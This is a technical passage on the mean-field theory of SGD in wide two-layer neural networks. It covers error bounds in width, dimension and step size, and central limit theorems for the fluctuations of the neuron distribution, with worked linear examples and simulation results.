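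$$\sup_{k\le T/\varepsilon}\big|R_N(W_k)-R(\bar\mu_{k\varepsilon})\big|\le Ke^{KT}\,\frac{\sqrt{\log N}+z}{\sqrt N}+Ke^{KT}\big(\sqrt{D+\log N}+z\big)\sqrt\varepsilon.$$

(B) If SGD also trains the output weights, the same bound holds with $e^{KT^3}$ in place of $e^{KT}$, provided that

$$\varepsilon\le\frac1{K_0\,(D+\log N+z^2)\,e^{K_0T^3}}.$$

The $T^3$ in the exponent comes from the growth of the output weights. Under exact gradients in continuous time, the loss never rises, so the root-mean-square prediction error stays bounded. An output weight changes at a rate of at most that error times the bound on $\sigma$, so it grows at most linearly in time. The force between two neurons contains the product of their output weights, so the rate at which small gaps grow is at most of order $(1+t)^2$. Integrating this rate up to $T$ gives an exponent of order $T^3$. A single SGD step can raise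 the loss, so this argument doesn't apply to SGD directly. The condition on $\varepsilon$ keeps SGD close enough to gradient descent to control the weights.

Deliberately added noise makes trained output weights harder to analyze, because Gaussian noise can make a weight arbitrarily large. For trained output weights with added noise, the 2019 paper obtains an error bound that still contains $D$ in the width term and is doubly exponential in $T$. This bound is small only if $T$ grows more slowly than $\log\log N$. With fixed output weights, added noise changes the bound in (A) only by a logarithm.

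### Dimension and width, dimension and step size

The 2018 bound is small only if $N$ is much larger than $D$ and $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/D$. For images with 784 pixels, the network would need many times 785 neurons. The 2019 bound no longer requires $N$ to be much larger than $D$, but it still requires $\varepsilon$ to be much smaller than $1/D$.

The width requirement came from the proof. In 2018, Mei and colleagues bounded the error in the force between neurons with a general inequality for random vectors that are sub-Gaussian in every direction. Such vectors can have length $\sqrt D$, so the bound has to allow for it. But the force has bounded length, and the calculation above shows that its average over $N$ neurons is then of order $1/\sqrt N$ in any dimension. (The 2018 proof also treats a real neuron as independent of the other neurons' partners. This is not quite true,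 since training ties it to their starting points. The 2019 proof evaluates the force at the ideal position instead, where the independence is exact.)

A width requirement that does not depend on $D$ is also consistent with a 1993 approximation theorem by Andrew Barron, which Mei and colleagues cite. In that theorem, the number of neurons needed to represent a function depends on the function's smoothness and not directly on the dimension.

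The step-size requirement is different, because a sampled gradient really does have length of order $\sqrt D$. Extending the linear example to $d$ inputs shows this exactly. Let the coordinates of $x$ be independent and equal to $\pm1$, let each neuron compute $w\cdot x$, and let $y=w_*\cdot x+\eta$ with noise variance $s^2$. If $u_k$ is $w_*$ minus the mean weight vector after $k$ steps, then

$$u_{k+1}=u_k-\varepsilon\,(u_k\cdot x_k+\eta_k)\,x_k.$$

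Since $\|x_k\|^2=d$, squaring and taking expectations gives

$$\mathbb E\|u_{k+1}\|^2=(1-2\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2d)\,\mathbb E\|u_k\|^2+\varepsilon^2d\,s^2.$$

The quantity $\|u_k\|^2$ is the network's squared error beyond the label noise. It decays to zero in the limit equation, but under SGD its mean settles at $\varepsilon d\,s^2/(2-\varepsilon d)$ if $\varepsilon d<2$ and grows without bound otherwise. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $s=1$, the mean settles at 0.005 with 10 inputs and 0.64 with 784, and training diverges with 3,000. The width does not appear in the recursion, so adding neurons at the same $\varepsilon$ neither reduces this error nor prevents divergence.

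The 2019 improvement is therefore of little use in the basic setting, where $\varepsilon=\alpha/N$, because keeping $\varepsilon$ much smaller than $1/D$ then requires $N$ to be much larger than $\alpha D$, which restores the old width requirement. The improvement helps when one chooses the step size separately from $N$. With $D=785$ and $N=800$ neurons, $\sqrt{D/N}$ is 0.99, but $\sqrt{(\log N)/N}$ is only 0.09. Choosing $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ reduces $\sqrt{D\varepsilon}$ to 0.09 as well, but each unit of training time then requires 100,000 samples instead of 800.

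The 2018 paper proves that SGD reaches a nearly optimal loss in telling two centred Gaussians apart if the width is at least a constant times the input dimension $d$. The 2019 paper proves that a width that does not grow with $d$ is enough when the Gaussians differ only in some directions. Both results use a number of samples proportional to $d$.

### What the bounds say in numbers

The table gives the bounds, without their exponential factors and constants, for two simulations by Mei and colleagues, both with 800 neurons. It uses $z=2$, which corresponds to a probability of about 98%.

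| Input dimension and step | 2018 error term | 2019 width term | 2019 step-size term |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d=40$, $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.009 |
| $d=320$, $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$ | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.063 |

The labels are $\pm1$, so a network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1, and knowing the loss to within 0.17 would be informative. But the run with $d=40$ lasted 10 units of training time. Even if $K$ were 1, the factor $e^{10}$ would increase 0.17 to about 3,700. This is far larger than the loss itself, which could not exceed 73 because the neurons in that run had outputs between −2.5 and 7.5.

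The bound depends heavily on $K$, whose value is unknown. Keeping the width term of the 2019 bound to at most 0.01 at $T=1$ takes about 2.5 million neurons if $K=1$, 86 million if $K=2$ and 280 billion if $K=5$. For the activation function just mentioned, the assumptions already require the constants behind $K$ to be at least 7.5.

The theorems thus show how the error bound scales, but they can't be used to estimate the error for a particular network or to decide whether it is wide enough. For fixed $T$, quadrupling the width and dividing the step size by four halves the bound, up to logarithmic factors.

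Mei and colleagues do not expect to remove the exponential growth in $T$ without further assumptions, because the general setting includes unstable dynamics, in which small gaps grow exponentially. A later section covers bounds that avoid this growth by assuming more structure.

### When the input dimension grows too

So far $d$ has been fixed while $N$ grew. An older line of work fixes the width $N$ and lets the input dimension $d$ grow. *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* (Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues, 2023) traces this approach to a 1995 study by David Saad and Sara Solla, and connects the two limits.

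They assume Gaussian inputs and labels from a second two-layer network, the teacher, which has a small number $r$ of neurons. A neuron's output depends on $x$ only through $w\cdot x$, and for Gaussian inputs the joint distribution of all these products depends only on the overlaps, meaning the inner products between weight vectors. One can therefore follow the overlaps instead of the weights. Let $Q_{ij}=W^i\cdot W^j$ be the overlap between two trained neurons. In units where each input coordinate has variance 1, the effective step is $\varepsilon=\alpha/(Nd)$ for their learning rate $\alpha$, and the overlaps approximately follow

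$$\frac{dQ_{ij}}{dt}=F_{ij}+\varepsilon d\;\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(W^i\cdot x)\,\sigma'(W^j\cdot x)\,(y-g(x))^2\big],$$

where $F_{ij}$ is the change under exact gradients. If $\varepsilon d$ stays bounded, every overlap stays within $e^{Ct}\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the solution, by a theorem of Veiga and colleagues from 2022.

The extra term is the one from the linear example. Each step adds a random vector with squared length of order $\varepsilon^2d$ to a neuron, and there are $1/\varepsilon$ steps per unit of time, so the squared lengths add up to order $\varepsilon d$ per unit of time. When $d$ is large, this sum is nearly deterministic. So if $\varepsilon d$ tends to a positive constant, the sampling noise becomes a deterministic term in the limit equation. This term can leave the loss on a plateau above zero even where training with exact gradients would learn the teacher perfectly. The condition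 that $\varepsilon$ be much smaller than $1/D$ therefore separates the limit without this term from the limit with it.

There are about $N^2$ overlaps, which is too many for wide networks. When $\varepsilon d$ is small, Arnaboldi and colleagues get by with $r+1$ numbers per neuron, namely its overlaps with the teacher's neurons and the squared length of whatever is left. If the starting distribution does not change under rotations, this costs an error in the loss of at most

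$$Ce^{CT}\,\frac{\sqrt{\log(NT)}+z}{\sqrt N},$$

again without $d$. Ignoring the overlaps between the leftover parts of different neurons simplifies the equations further and adds an error of order $1/\sqrt d$.

The error bound can still depend on dimension through the training time $T$. A randomly initialized neuron has an overlap of order $1/\sqrt d$ with the teacher, and zero overlap is often a stationary point. If the overlap grows exponentially from its initial value, it takes time proportional to $\log d$ to reach order 1, and $e^{CT}$ is then a power of $d$. For noisy SGD in general, Mei and colleagues suggest that getting close to the optimum can take time exponential in $D$.

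*Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Demir and Doğan, 2026) examines the case where the width $N$ and input dimension $d$ grow in proportion, the number of one-pass SGD steps is also proportional to $d$, and the learning rate is constant. With $\varepsilon=\alpha/N$, this case is exactly on the boundary, since $\varepsilon d=\alpha d/N$ does not vanish.

They split each neuron's input weights into a part along the teacher's directions and a complement. The inputs in the complement say nothing about the label, so one might expect the complement to stay as random as it was at the start. But a step changes the complement of neuron $i$ by

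$$-\frac\alpha N\,v_i\,h,$$

where $h$ is the complement of the current input and $v_i$ is a number that depends on the neuron. All neurons move along the same line $h$. Each step therefore adds about $(\alpha/N)^2\,d\,v_iv_j$ to the overlap between the complements of neurons $i$ and $j$. The products $v_iv_j$ do not average to zero, because all the $v_i$ depend on the same teacher-related part of the input. After a number of steps proportional to $d$, the contributions add up to order $(d/N)^2$, which stays constant as both grow. Two neurons then have an overlap that independent neurons would not have, and propagation of chaos no longer describes them.

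In a simulation with $d=N=1{,}000$, 2,000 steps and $\alpha=0.8$, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of complement overlaps rose from about 4 at the start to 63.3 on average over five runs. One direction shared across the network accounted for roughly 5.5% of the average squared length of the complements. Demir and Doğan also found that the network predicted better on new data when they froze the directions of the complements than when they trained them with SGD. These simulations used rectified linear units, while the theorems require an activation with three bounded derivatives.

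### Two Gaussians

The most direct test of the limit equation at finite width is the two-Gaussian task of Mei and colleagues. Inputs labeled $+1$ have standard deviation $1+\Delta$ in every coordinate, and inputs labeled $-1$ have $1-\Delta$. The close match between SGD and the limit equation described earlier comes from a run with 800 neurons, $d=40$, $\Delta=0.8$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, which compared histograms of the weight vectors' lengths after 1,000, 4 million and 10 million steps.

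The theoretical curves are also approximate. The calculation sets the input dimension to infinity, represents the distribution of lengths by 400 values, each standing for a whole sphere of neurons, and pools 100 repetitions. The agreement therefore tests the effects of finite width and finite dimension together. It is a weaker test of sampling noise, because $\varepsilon$ is roughly $N^{-2}$ and $\sqrt{D\varepsilon}$ is only 0.006. The run used 10 million samples to train 32,000 weights.

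For $\Delta=0.2$, using one length instead of 400 was enough to reproduce the loss curve. The weight vectors all start with a length near 0.8, and in this case their lengths stay close together throughout training.

The SGD failure described in an earlier section came from a separate experiment, with $d=320$, $\Delta=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$. Mei and colleagues used the limit equation to design it, looking for an activation function under which a distribution concentrated at $w=0$ attracts nearby distributions. If the activation's value at zero is −2.5, the stability condition requires it to curve downwards there, so they gave it a dip just above zero. With all weights at zero, the network outputs −2.5 for every input and has a loss of 7.25.

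In the failed run, weight vectors that started with lengths near 0.1 shrank almost to zero, and the network misclassified half of the inputs. The successful run started from lengths near 0.4. Both runs followed the limit equation with only 2.5 neurons per input dimension, far too few for the 2018 bound to be small. No version of the theorem covers this experiment, because the activation has a kink at zero, which makes the force on a neuron jump at $w=0$, where the neurons end up.

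A third experiment used rectified linear units with trained output weights and offsets, again with 800 neurons and 320 inputs. The reduced equation had four dimensions instead of one. It matched SGD well up to about a million steps, including long stretches when the loss barely moved, and less well after that. The gap between the equation and SGD was smaller when the Gaussians differed in more directions.

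### Histograms on MNIST

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos plot output-weight histograms for networks trained on MNIST, with widths from 1,000 to 250,000. They compare these networks only with each other, not with a solution of the limit equation. The histograms are nearly identical at 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 neurons, which shows that the distribution settles as the width grows, but not that it approaches $\bar\mu_t$.

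The histograms also cannot show how fast the error shrinks as width grows. If a bin holds 5% of independent values, its typical error is 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 values, 0.2 for 10,000 and 0.04 for 250,000. Errors of order $1/\sqrt N$ would therefore already be hard to see at width 10,000, and so would errors that shrink somewhat more slowly.

Besides having a softmax output, which the theorem doesn't cover, the experiment violates the theorem's assumption that every step uses a fresh image. At widths 100,000 and 250,000, training for one unit of time requires reusing some of the 60,000 training images.

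## What random fluctuations remain, and how are they distributed?

In the linear example, the mean weight had a standard deviation of about 0.075 with 100 neurons and 0.0075 with 10,000. Multiplied by $\sqrt N$, both numbers become 0.75. The same magnification works for other networks and other test functions. The fluctuation process is

$$\eta^N_t=\sqrt N\,(\mu^N_t-\bar\mu_t),$$

and as $N$ grows it converges in distribution to a Gaussian process $\eta$. (This $\eta$ has nothing to do with the label noise of the linear example.) A wide network therefore behaves approximately like $\bar\mu_t+\eta_t/\sqrt N$. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos proved this central limit theorem in a second paper, for neurons $c\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$ with trained output weights. Descours and colleagues proved it in 2022 for bounded neurons, with mini-batches and added noise.

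### Why the limit is not a measure

At finite width, $\eta^N_t$ is a signed measure with total mass zero. It is positive where the network has more neurons than the law-of-large-numbers limit predicts and negative where it has fewer. As the width grows, $\eta^N_t$ converges to a limit $\eta_t$ that is too rough to be a signed measure.

Suppose each neuron has one parameter, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and divide this interval into $n$ equal bins. For large $N$, the value of $\eta_0^N$ on a bin is nearly Gaussian with variance $\frac1n(1-\frac1n)$, so its average absolute value is about $0.8/\sqrt n$. The absolute values over all $n$ bins therefore add up to about $0.8\sqrt n$, which is 8 for 100 bins and 80 for 10,000. The sum grows without limit as the bins get finer, whereas for a signed measure it would stay bounded.

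Averages of smooth functions cause no such trouble, because the positive and negative values in neighbouring bins largely cancel. By the ordinary central limit theorem, $\langle f,\eta_0^N\rangle$ converges to a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance $\operatorname{Var}f(W_0)$, where $W_0$ is a random starting position. One can therefore treat $\eta_t$ as a rule that assigns a number $\langle f,\eta_t\rangle$ to every smooth $f$. Such a rule belongs to the dual of a Sobolev space, a space of functions with a norm that includes derivatives:

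$$\|f\|_J^2=\sum_{|k|\le J}\int|D^kf(w)|^2\,dw,\qquad\|\eta\|_{-J}=\sup_f\frac{|\langle f,\eta\rangle|}{\|f\|_J}.$$

The second norm measures the distance between two fluctuations, which gives convergence of the path a precise meaning. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos use these norms on a bounded region, since their assumptions keep all neurons inside such a region up to time $T$. Descours and colleagues use the whole parameter space and give less weight to the values of $f$ at points far from the origin.

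For neurons with $D=785$ parameters, the first theorem requires $J\ge1{,}186$ derivatives and the second at least 1,579. These numbers are large because a function in $D$ dimensions needs more than $D/2$ square-integrable derivatives before the norm controls its value at a point, and several compactness steps in the proof each require about $D/2$ more. This rarely restricts the choice of $f$, because the second theorem allows any function with bounded derivatives of every order. It does not cover the fraction of neurons with a positive output weight, because that fraction is the average of a discontinuous function.

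### The equation, term by term

Start from the equation for $\langle f,\mu^N_t\rangle$ with the sampling martingale $M^N_t$, subtract the limit equation and multiply by $\sqrt N$. Both equations contain the product $Q$ of a prediction error and an average over neurons. Write $g_s(x)=\langle\sigma_*(\cdot,x),\bar\mu_s\rangle$ for the limiting prediction. The magnified difference between the two products is

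$$(y-g_s)\,\langle\nabla f\cdot\nabla\sigma_*,\eta_s^N\rangle-\langle\sigma_*,\eta_s^N\rangle\,\langle\nabla f\cdot\nabla\sigma_*,\bar\mu_s\rangle-\frac1{\sqrt N}\langle\sigma_*,\eta_s^N\rangle\,\langle\nabla f\cdot\nabla\sigma_*,\eta_s^N\rangle,$$

where $\sigma_*$ stands for $\sigma_*(\cdot,x)$. The last term is quadratic in the fluctuation and vanishes as $N\to\infty$. The Taylor remainder and the rounding of time, both of order $1/N$, vanish too, since $\sqrt N$ magnifies them only to order $1/\sqrt N$. With the same shorthand, this leaves a linear equation:

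$$\begin{aligned}\langle f,\eta_t\rangle=\langle f,\eta_0\rangle&+\alpha\int_0^t\mathbb E_\pi\big[(y-g_s)\,\langle\nabla f\cdot\nabla\sigma_*,\eta_s\rangle\big]ds\\&-\alpha\int_0^t\mathbb E_\pi\big[\langle\sigma_*,\eta_s\rangle\,\langle\nabla f\cdot\nabla\sigma_*,\bar\mu_s\rangle\big]ds+\langle f,\mathcal G_t\rangle.\end{aligned}$$

The first integral describes transport. A surplus of neurons in some region drifts with the limiting velocity field, as all the neurons do.

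The second integral describes feedback. A surplus changes the prediction at $x$ by $\langle\sigma_*(\cdot,x),\eta_s\rangle/\sqrt N$, which changes the prediction error by the opposite amount. This error enters every neuron's update, so a disturbance in one region affects the whole network.

The Gaussian forcing $\mathcal G$ is the limit of $\sqrt N M^N$. With batches of $B$ fresh examples, one step contributes a conditional variance of $\frac{\alpha^2}{N^2B}\operatorname{Var}_\pi(Q)$ to $M^N$. Multiplying by $N$ and adding up $Nt$ steps gives an integral over time. For two test functions and times $s\le t$,

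$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(\langle f_1,\mathcal G_s\rangle,\langle f_2,\mathcal G_t\rangle\big)=\frac{\alpha^2}B\int_0^s\operatorname{Cov}_\pi\big(Q_r[f_1],Q_r[f_2]\big)\,dr,$$

$$Q_r[f](x,y)=(y-g_r(x))\,\langle\nabla f\cdot\nabla\sigma_*(\cdot,x),\bar\mu_r\rangle.$$

The forcing is Gaussian because it is the sum of many uncorrelated effects, each small compared with the total. The largest step in $M^N$ is at most of order $N^{-3/4}$, so at most of order $N^{-1/4}$ after magnification. The accumulated variance also becomes deterministic, because $\mu^N$ approaches $\bar\mu$.

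The only remaining sources of randomness in the equation are the draw of the starting parameters, which determines $\eta_0$, and the draw of the training examples, which determines $\mathcal G$.

Descours and colleagues write $\mathbb E[1/|B_\infty|]$ in place of $1/B$, where $|B_\infty|$ is the limit of possibly random batch sizes. But their assumptions make the sizes of different batches independent, and independent whole numbers can converge only if they eventually all equal the same constant, so the expectation is just $1/B$. If batch sizes kept varying at random, the variance calculation would give the average of $1/B$, but the theorem as stated does not cover this case.

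### The linear example again

Each neuron in the linear example computes $wx$, with $x=\pm1$ and label noise of variance $s^2$. Choose $f(w)=w$ and let $h_t=\langle f,\eta_t\rangle$ be the magnified deviation of the mean weight. The transport term is zero, because $\nabla f\cdot\nabla\sigma_*=x$ is the same for every neuron and $\eta_t$ has total mass zero. The feedback term is $-\alpha h_t$: if the mean weight is too high, the prediction is too high, and training pulls every weight back. Since $Q_r[f]$ has variance $s^2$, the equation becomes

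$$dh_t=-\alpha h_t\,dt+\frac{\alpha s}{\sqrt B}\,d\beta_t,\qquad\operatorname{Var}(h_0)=v,$$

where $\beta_t$ is a standard Brownian motion. Its solution has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(h_t)=v\,e^{-2\alpha t}+\frac{\alpha s^2}{2B}\big(1-e^{-2\alpha t}\big).$$

For $B=1$, this is exactly $N$ times the large-$N$ variance calculated earlier from the SGD recursion.

With $f(w)=w^2$, the transport term no longer vanishes. The limiting mean is $m(t)=1-e^{-\alpha t}$, and all weights increase at rate $\alpha(1-m)$. The average of $w^2$ grows faster when the average weight is above its limit, which contributes $2\alpha(1-m)h_t$ to the rate of change of $\langle w^2,\eta_t\rangle$. The feedback contributes $-2\alpha m\,h_t$. The two terms cancel at $m=\frac12$, and after that the feedback is stronger.

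A central limit theorem also lets us estimate how many neurons a given accuracy requires, which the compactness proof of the law of large numbers does not. With $\alpha=s=v=t=B=1$, the variance of $h_t$ is 0.568. The prediction lies within 0.01 of its limit with probability 95% if $1.96\sqrt{0.568/N}\le0.01$, which requires about 22,000 neurons. This estimate relies on the Gaussian approximation, and the theorem does not bound the approximation's error at a given width.

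### From the derivation to a theorem

The theorem of Descours and colleagues requires smooth, bounded neurons, initial parameters drawn from a bounded region, and labels with finite moments of high order. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos allow neurons of the form $c\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$, which are unbounded in $c$, but also require bounded inputs and labels. Both theorems exclude Gaussian initial parameters, although the corresponding laws of large numbers allow them.

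As in the law of large numbers, the proof shows that the processes $\eta^N$ are tight and that all their limits coincide. For tightness, Descours and colleagues use the ideal neurons of the coupling method. Let $\bar\mu^N_t$ be their empirical measure. Then

$$\eta^N_t=\sqrt N(\mu_t^N-\bar\mu_t^N)+\sqrt N(\bar\mu_t^N-\bar\mu_t).$$

The second part is a normalized sum of independent terms, so its integral against any fixed $f$ has bounded variance. Bounding its dual norm requires summing these variances over infinitely many basis functions. The sum converges only if functions in the space have more than $D/2$ additional derivatives, which is one reason $J$ is large.

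Grönwall's inequality bounds the first part once the transport term is controlled. That term contains $\nabla f$, which has one derivative fewer than $f$, so the norm does not control it directly. Integration by parts moves the derivative from the unknown function to the known coefficient. In one dimension, for instance, $\int a\,h\,h'=-\frac12\int a'h^2$ for a smooth coefficient $a$ and a function $h$ that vanishes at infinity. The right-hand side contains no derivative of $h$, so the norm can bound it and Grönwall's inequality applies.

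The limit equation is linear, so the difference between two solutions with the same initial value $\eta_0$ and forcing $\mathcal G$ satisfies the equation with zero initial value and zero forcing. Grönwall's inequality shows that this difference is zero, so $\eta_0$ and $\mathcal G$ determine the solution $\eta$. Determining the distribution of $\eta$ also requires the joint distribution of $\eta_0$ and $\mathcal G$, because their effects could reinforce or cancel each other if they were correlated.

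The 2022 proof did not show that they are independent. At finite width the two are dependent, because the size of each sampling error depends on the current network and therefore on the starting parameters. In their June 2026 paper, Descours and colleagues acknowledge this gap and close it by proving that, in the limit, future increments of $\mathcal G$ are independent of the past of $\eta$.

### Added noise and the threshold at 3/4

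The law of large numbers tolerates added noise of size $N^{-\beta}$ for every $\beta>\frac12$, but the central limit theorem requires $\beta>\frac34$. The reason is again the squared noise, which adds $tN^{1-2\beta}$ to the mean square of each coordinate up to time $t$. Multiplying by $\sqrt N$ turns this into

$$t\,N^{3/2-2\beta},$$

which vanishes for $\beta>\frac34$, equals $t$ for $\beta=\frac34$ and diverges for smaller $\beta$.

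The table shows sizes at width 20,000 after one unit of training time, for standard Gaussian noise and one parameter per neuron. The last column gives the order of the magnified random deviation that the added noise causes in the average of $w^2$.

| $\beta$ | Shift in the mean of $w^2$ | Shift times $\sqrt N$ | Random part times $\sqrt N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 3/4 | 0.007 | 1 | 0.08 |
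| 0.6 | 0.14 | 20 | 0.4 |

At the threshold, the shift is as large as the fluctuations, while the random part still vanishes as $N$ grows. Descours and colleagues prove that at $\beta=\frac34$, with one parameter per neuron, the equation for $\langle w^2,\eta_t\rangle$ gains the term $t\,\mathbb E[\omega^2]$. This term is deterministic, so it moves the centre of the distribution without widening it, although they describe the effect in their abstract as a variance that diverges with time.

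The obstacle at $\beta=\frac34$ is therefore the choice of centre. Measuring deviations instead from the solution of a limit equation that includes the small diffusion term $\frac12N^{1-2\beta}\Delta p$ would remove the shift, and the estimates above suggest that the fluctuations would then stay of order $1/\sqrt N$ for every $\beta>\frac12$.

To test the threshold, Descours and colleagues trained networks of 20,000 neurons on the two-Gaussian task in one dimension, with $\alpha=0.1$, single examples and added noise of variance 0.01 before scaling. They tracked the magnified deviation of the mean of $w^2$ up to $t=8$ and repeated this 20,000 times. The curves for different $\beta>\frac34$ agreed with one another, but those for $\beta\le\frac34$ differed from them. At $\beta=\frac34$ the difference grew linearly in time, as the theory predicts.

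A network of 250,000 neurons stood in for the exact limit. A single run at that width still has a random error of about $\sqrt{20{,}000/250{,}000}\approx0.28$ times the typical fluctuation at width 20,000, so the differences between curves are better evidence than their absolute level.

### Do larger batches reduce the total variance?

The factor $1/B$ appears in the forcing term of the fluctuation equation. Descours and colleagues point out that one can infer little about the variance of $\eta$ from this alone, because the equation's terms may depend on one another. They looked for evidence in experiments, described in an earlier section, where the variance across trained networks fell as batches grew.

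In the two-Gaussian task, with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, those experiments used 1,000 networks to estimate each variance and made ten estimates for each batch size. If the sampled values are Gaussian, each estimate has a relative error of about 4%. The MNIST test used only 30 networks per estimate, which gives a relative error of about 26%. Averaging ten repetitions reduces the error to about 8%, which is enough to show a clear decline in variance but not to establish that it follows $1/B$.

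### An exact formula for the variance

In June 2026 Descours and colleagues settled the question by solving the fluctuation equation. To find the variance of $\langle\varphi,\eta_t\rangle$ at a chosen final time $t$, they let the test function change during training so that it exactly compensates for transport and feedback. This function $f(s,w)$ satisfies

$$\partial_sf+\alpha\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[(y-g_s(x))\,\nabla f\cdot\nabla\sigma_*(w,x)-\langle\nabla f(s,\cdot)\cdot\nabla\sigma_*(\cdot,x),\bar\mu_s\rangle\,\sigma_*(w,x)\Big]=0,$$

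with $f(t,w)=\varphi(w)$, and one solves it backwards from time $t$ to time 0. Up to a constant, $f(s,w)$ measures how much a little extra mass at position $w$ at time $s$ would change the final average of $\varphi$. The extra mass drifts with the velocity field, which accounts for the first term in the brackets. It also changes the predictions, and thereby the motion of all other neurons, which accounts for the second.

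With this choice, $\langle\varphi,\eta_t\rangle$ is the sum of $\langle f(0,\cdot),\eta_0\rangle$ and an accumulated contribution from the forcing. The two parts are Gaussian and independent, so their variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}\langle\varphi,\eta_t\rangle=\operatorname{Var}f(0,W_0)+\frac{\alpha^2}B\int_0^t\operatorname{Var}_\pi\big(Q_s[f(s,\cdot)]\big)\,ds.$$

In the linear example with $\varphi(w)=w$, the solution is $f(s,w)=e^{-\alpha(t-s)}w$ plus a term that does not depend on $w$. A disturbance at time $s$ shrinks by the factor $e^{-\alpha(t-s)}$ by time $t$, so late samples matter more than early ones. Substituting this $f$ gives the variance of $h_t$ found above.

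Neither $f$ nor the integral depends on $B$, so the total variance is a constant plus another constant divided by $B$. Larger batches reduce the variance or leave it unchanged, but they cannot reduce it below the first term, which comes from the starting parameters.

A similar formula gives covariances between different test functions at different times. For $s\le t$, one solves the backward equation from $s$ for the first function and from $t$ for the second. The variances in the formula become covariances, and the integral runs up to $s$. Choosing $\varphi=\sigma_*(\cdot,x)$ gives the variance of the network's prediction at $x$.

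### A test against 20,000 trained networks

Descours and colleagues tested the formula on a one-dimensional regression task. The input $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, the label is $x^3$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05, and each neuron computes $\tanh(wx+b)$. As a benchmark, they trained 20,000 networks of 2,000 neurons each for 20,000 steps ($t=10$), with batches of 20 and $\alpha=600$. The variance estimated from these runs had a relative error of about 1%.

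To evaluate the formula, they solved the backward equation on a grid of points $(w,b)$ with spacing 0.02. They used the recorded training path of one network with 10,000 neurons instead of solving the limit equation for $\bar\mu$. To see how much this random substitute affected the result, they repeated the calculation with 16 such networks and compared the results with the benchmark at 25 inputs.

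The formula reproduced how the variance depends on the input, and the spread across the 16 repetitions was moderate. Descours and colleagues describe the agreement as good and qualitative, and attribute the remaining differences mainly to the random substitute for $\bar\mu$. The benchmark may also contribute, because with $\alpha=600$ and 2,000 neurons the effective step size is 0.3, which is not small. In the linear example, a step of this size makes the long-run sampling variance about 18% larger than its limiting value.

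They aim to replace deep ensembles, a common way of judging how far to trust a prediction. An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks, and the spread of their predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty. The formula would give this spread without training many networks.

The backward calculation does not yet save computation. By the paper's estimate, the number of operations in the training runs grows like $BN^2t$ times the number of networks, here about $1.6\times10^{13}$ for all inputs together. For the backward calculation, the number of operations is on the order of the number of grid points times 10,000 sampled inputs times the 100,000 steps of the wide network. If the grid covers a square of side 2, it has about 10,000 points, so a single input takes about $10^{13}$ operations. Practical ensembles contain far fewer than 20,000 networks, so training them takes even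 less computation. For neurons with hundreds of parameters, a grid is infeasible and the backward equation needs a different numerical method.

The formula also covers only one part of uncertainty, the variation in predictions between training runs, which shrinks as the network gets wider. In the linear example with 10,000 neurons, the prediction varies by about 0.0075 between runs, whereas label noise makes a new label differ from the true signal by about 1. The formula does not include this noise or any error common to all runs.

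Descours and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that separately trained networks reach distinct regions of parameter space and make usefully different predictions, which may also explain some of the success of deep ensembles. The theory excludes this effect because, in the mean-field limit, all runs from the same starting distribution stay close to a single path. The formula can therefore describe only small deviations from that path.

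### Losses and other nonlinear quantities

The population loss is not an average of a test function, because it contains the square of the prediction. In October 2026, Descours and Lacour extended the theorem to such quantities with the delta method, a standard tool of statistics. Let $\Phi$ be a quantity computed from the distribution of neurons that is differentiable with respect to the dual Sobolev norm. At any fixed time $t$,

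$$\sqrt N\,\big(\Phi(\mu_t^N)-\Phi(\bar\mu_t)\big)\to D\Phi(\bar\mu_t)\,\eta_t\quad\text{in distribution}.$$

The proof is a first-order Taylor expansion. The deviation $\eta^N_t/\sqrt N$ is small, so after multiplication by $\sqrt N$ only the first-order term, given by the derivative $D\Phi$, remains in the limit. The limit is Gaussian because it is a linear function of a Gaussian process. If the derivative has the form $D\Phi(\bar\mu_t)\,\eta=\langle\varphi,\eta\rangle$ for a smooth bounded $\varphi$, using $\varphi$ in the backward equation gives the variance. For the population loss, $\varphi$ is the function $\Psi(\cdot\,;\bar\mu_t)$, which describes how the loss changes when a neuron is added.

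In the linear example the loss is $\frac12[(1-m)^2+s^2]$, and its magnified fluctuation is $-(1-m(t))\,h_t$. With 100 neurons and all constants equal to 1, the loss at $t=1$ has a standard deviation of about 0.028 around its limit of 0.57. Close to the minimum, where $m=1$, the derivative vanishes and the Gaussian limit becomes zero, so the theorem is still true but no longer describes the shape of the fluctuations. The remaining fluctuation comes from the second-order term $h_t^2/(2N)$, which is never negative and is of order $1/N$.

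Descours and Lacour apply their result to an estimate of a material's thermal diffusivity, computed from a network that has learned the material's temperature as a function of time and position. The estimate is the number $\lambda$ for which the time derivative of the learned temperature best matches $\lambda$ times its spatial Laplacian. This number is a ratio of two integrals, both quadratic in the distribution of neurons. Its fluctuations are asymptotically Gaussian as long as the denominator is not zero in the limit.

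They also ask when some observed quantities $\Phi$ are enough to determine another quantity $Q$, at least locally. A necessary condition is that every small change in the distribution that leaves $\Phi$ unchanged to first order also leaves $Q$ unchanged to first order. They prove that this condition is sufficient if it holds throughout a neighbourhood and the rank of $D\Phi$ is constant there. For instance, the two integrals determine the thermal diffusivity, even though they are far from determining the full distribution of neurons.

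### Other accounts of the same fluctuations

Descours and colleagues note that larger batches weaken the forcing, and they credit this observation to the formal derivation by Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden let the batch size grow with the width until the sampling noise is negligible and SGD behaves like exact gradient descent. This corresponds to dropping $\mathcal G$ from the fluctuation equation, which leaves only the randomness of the starting parameters.

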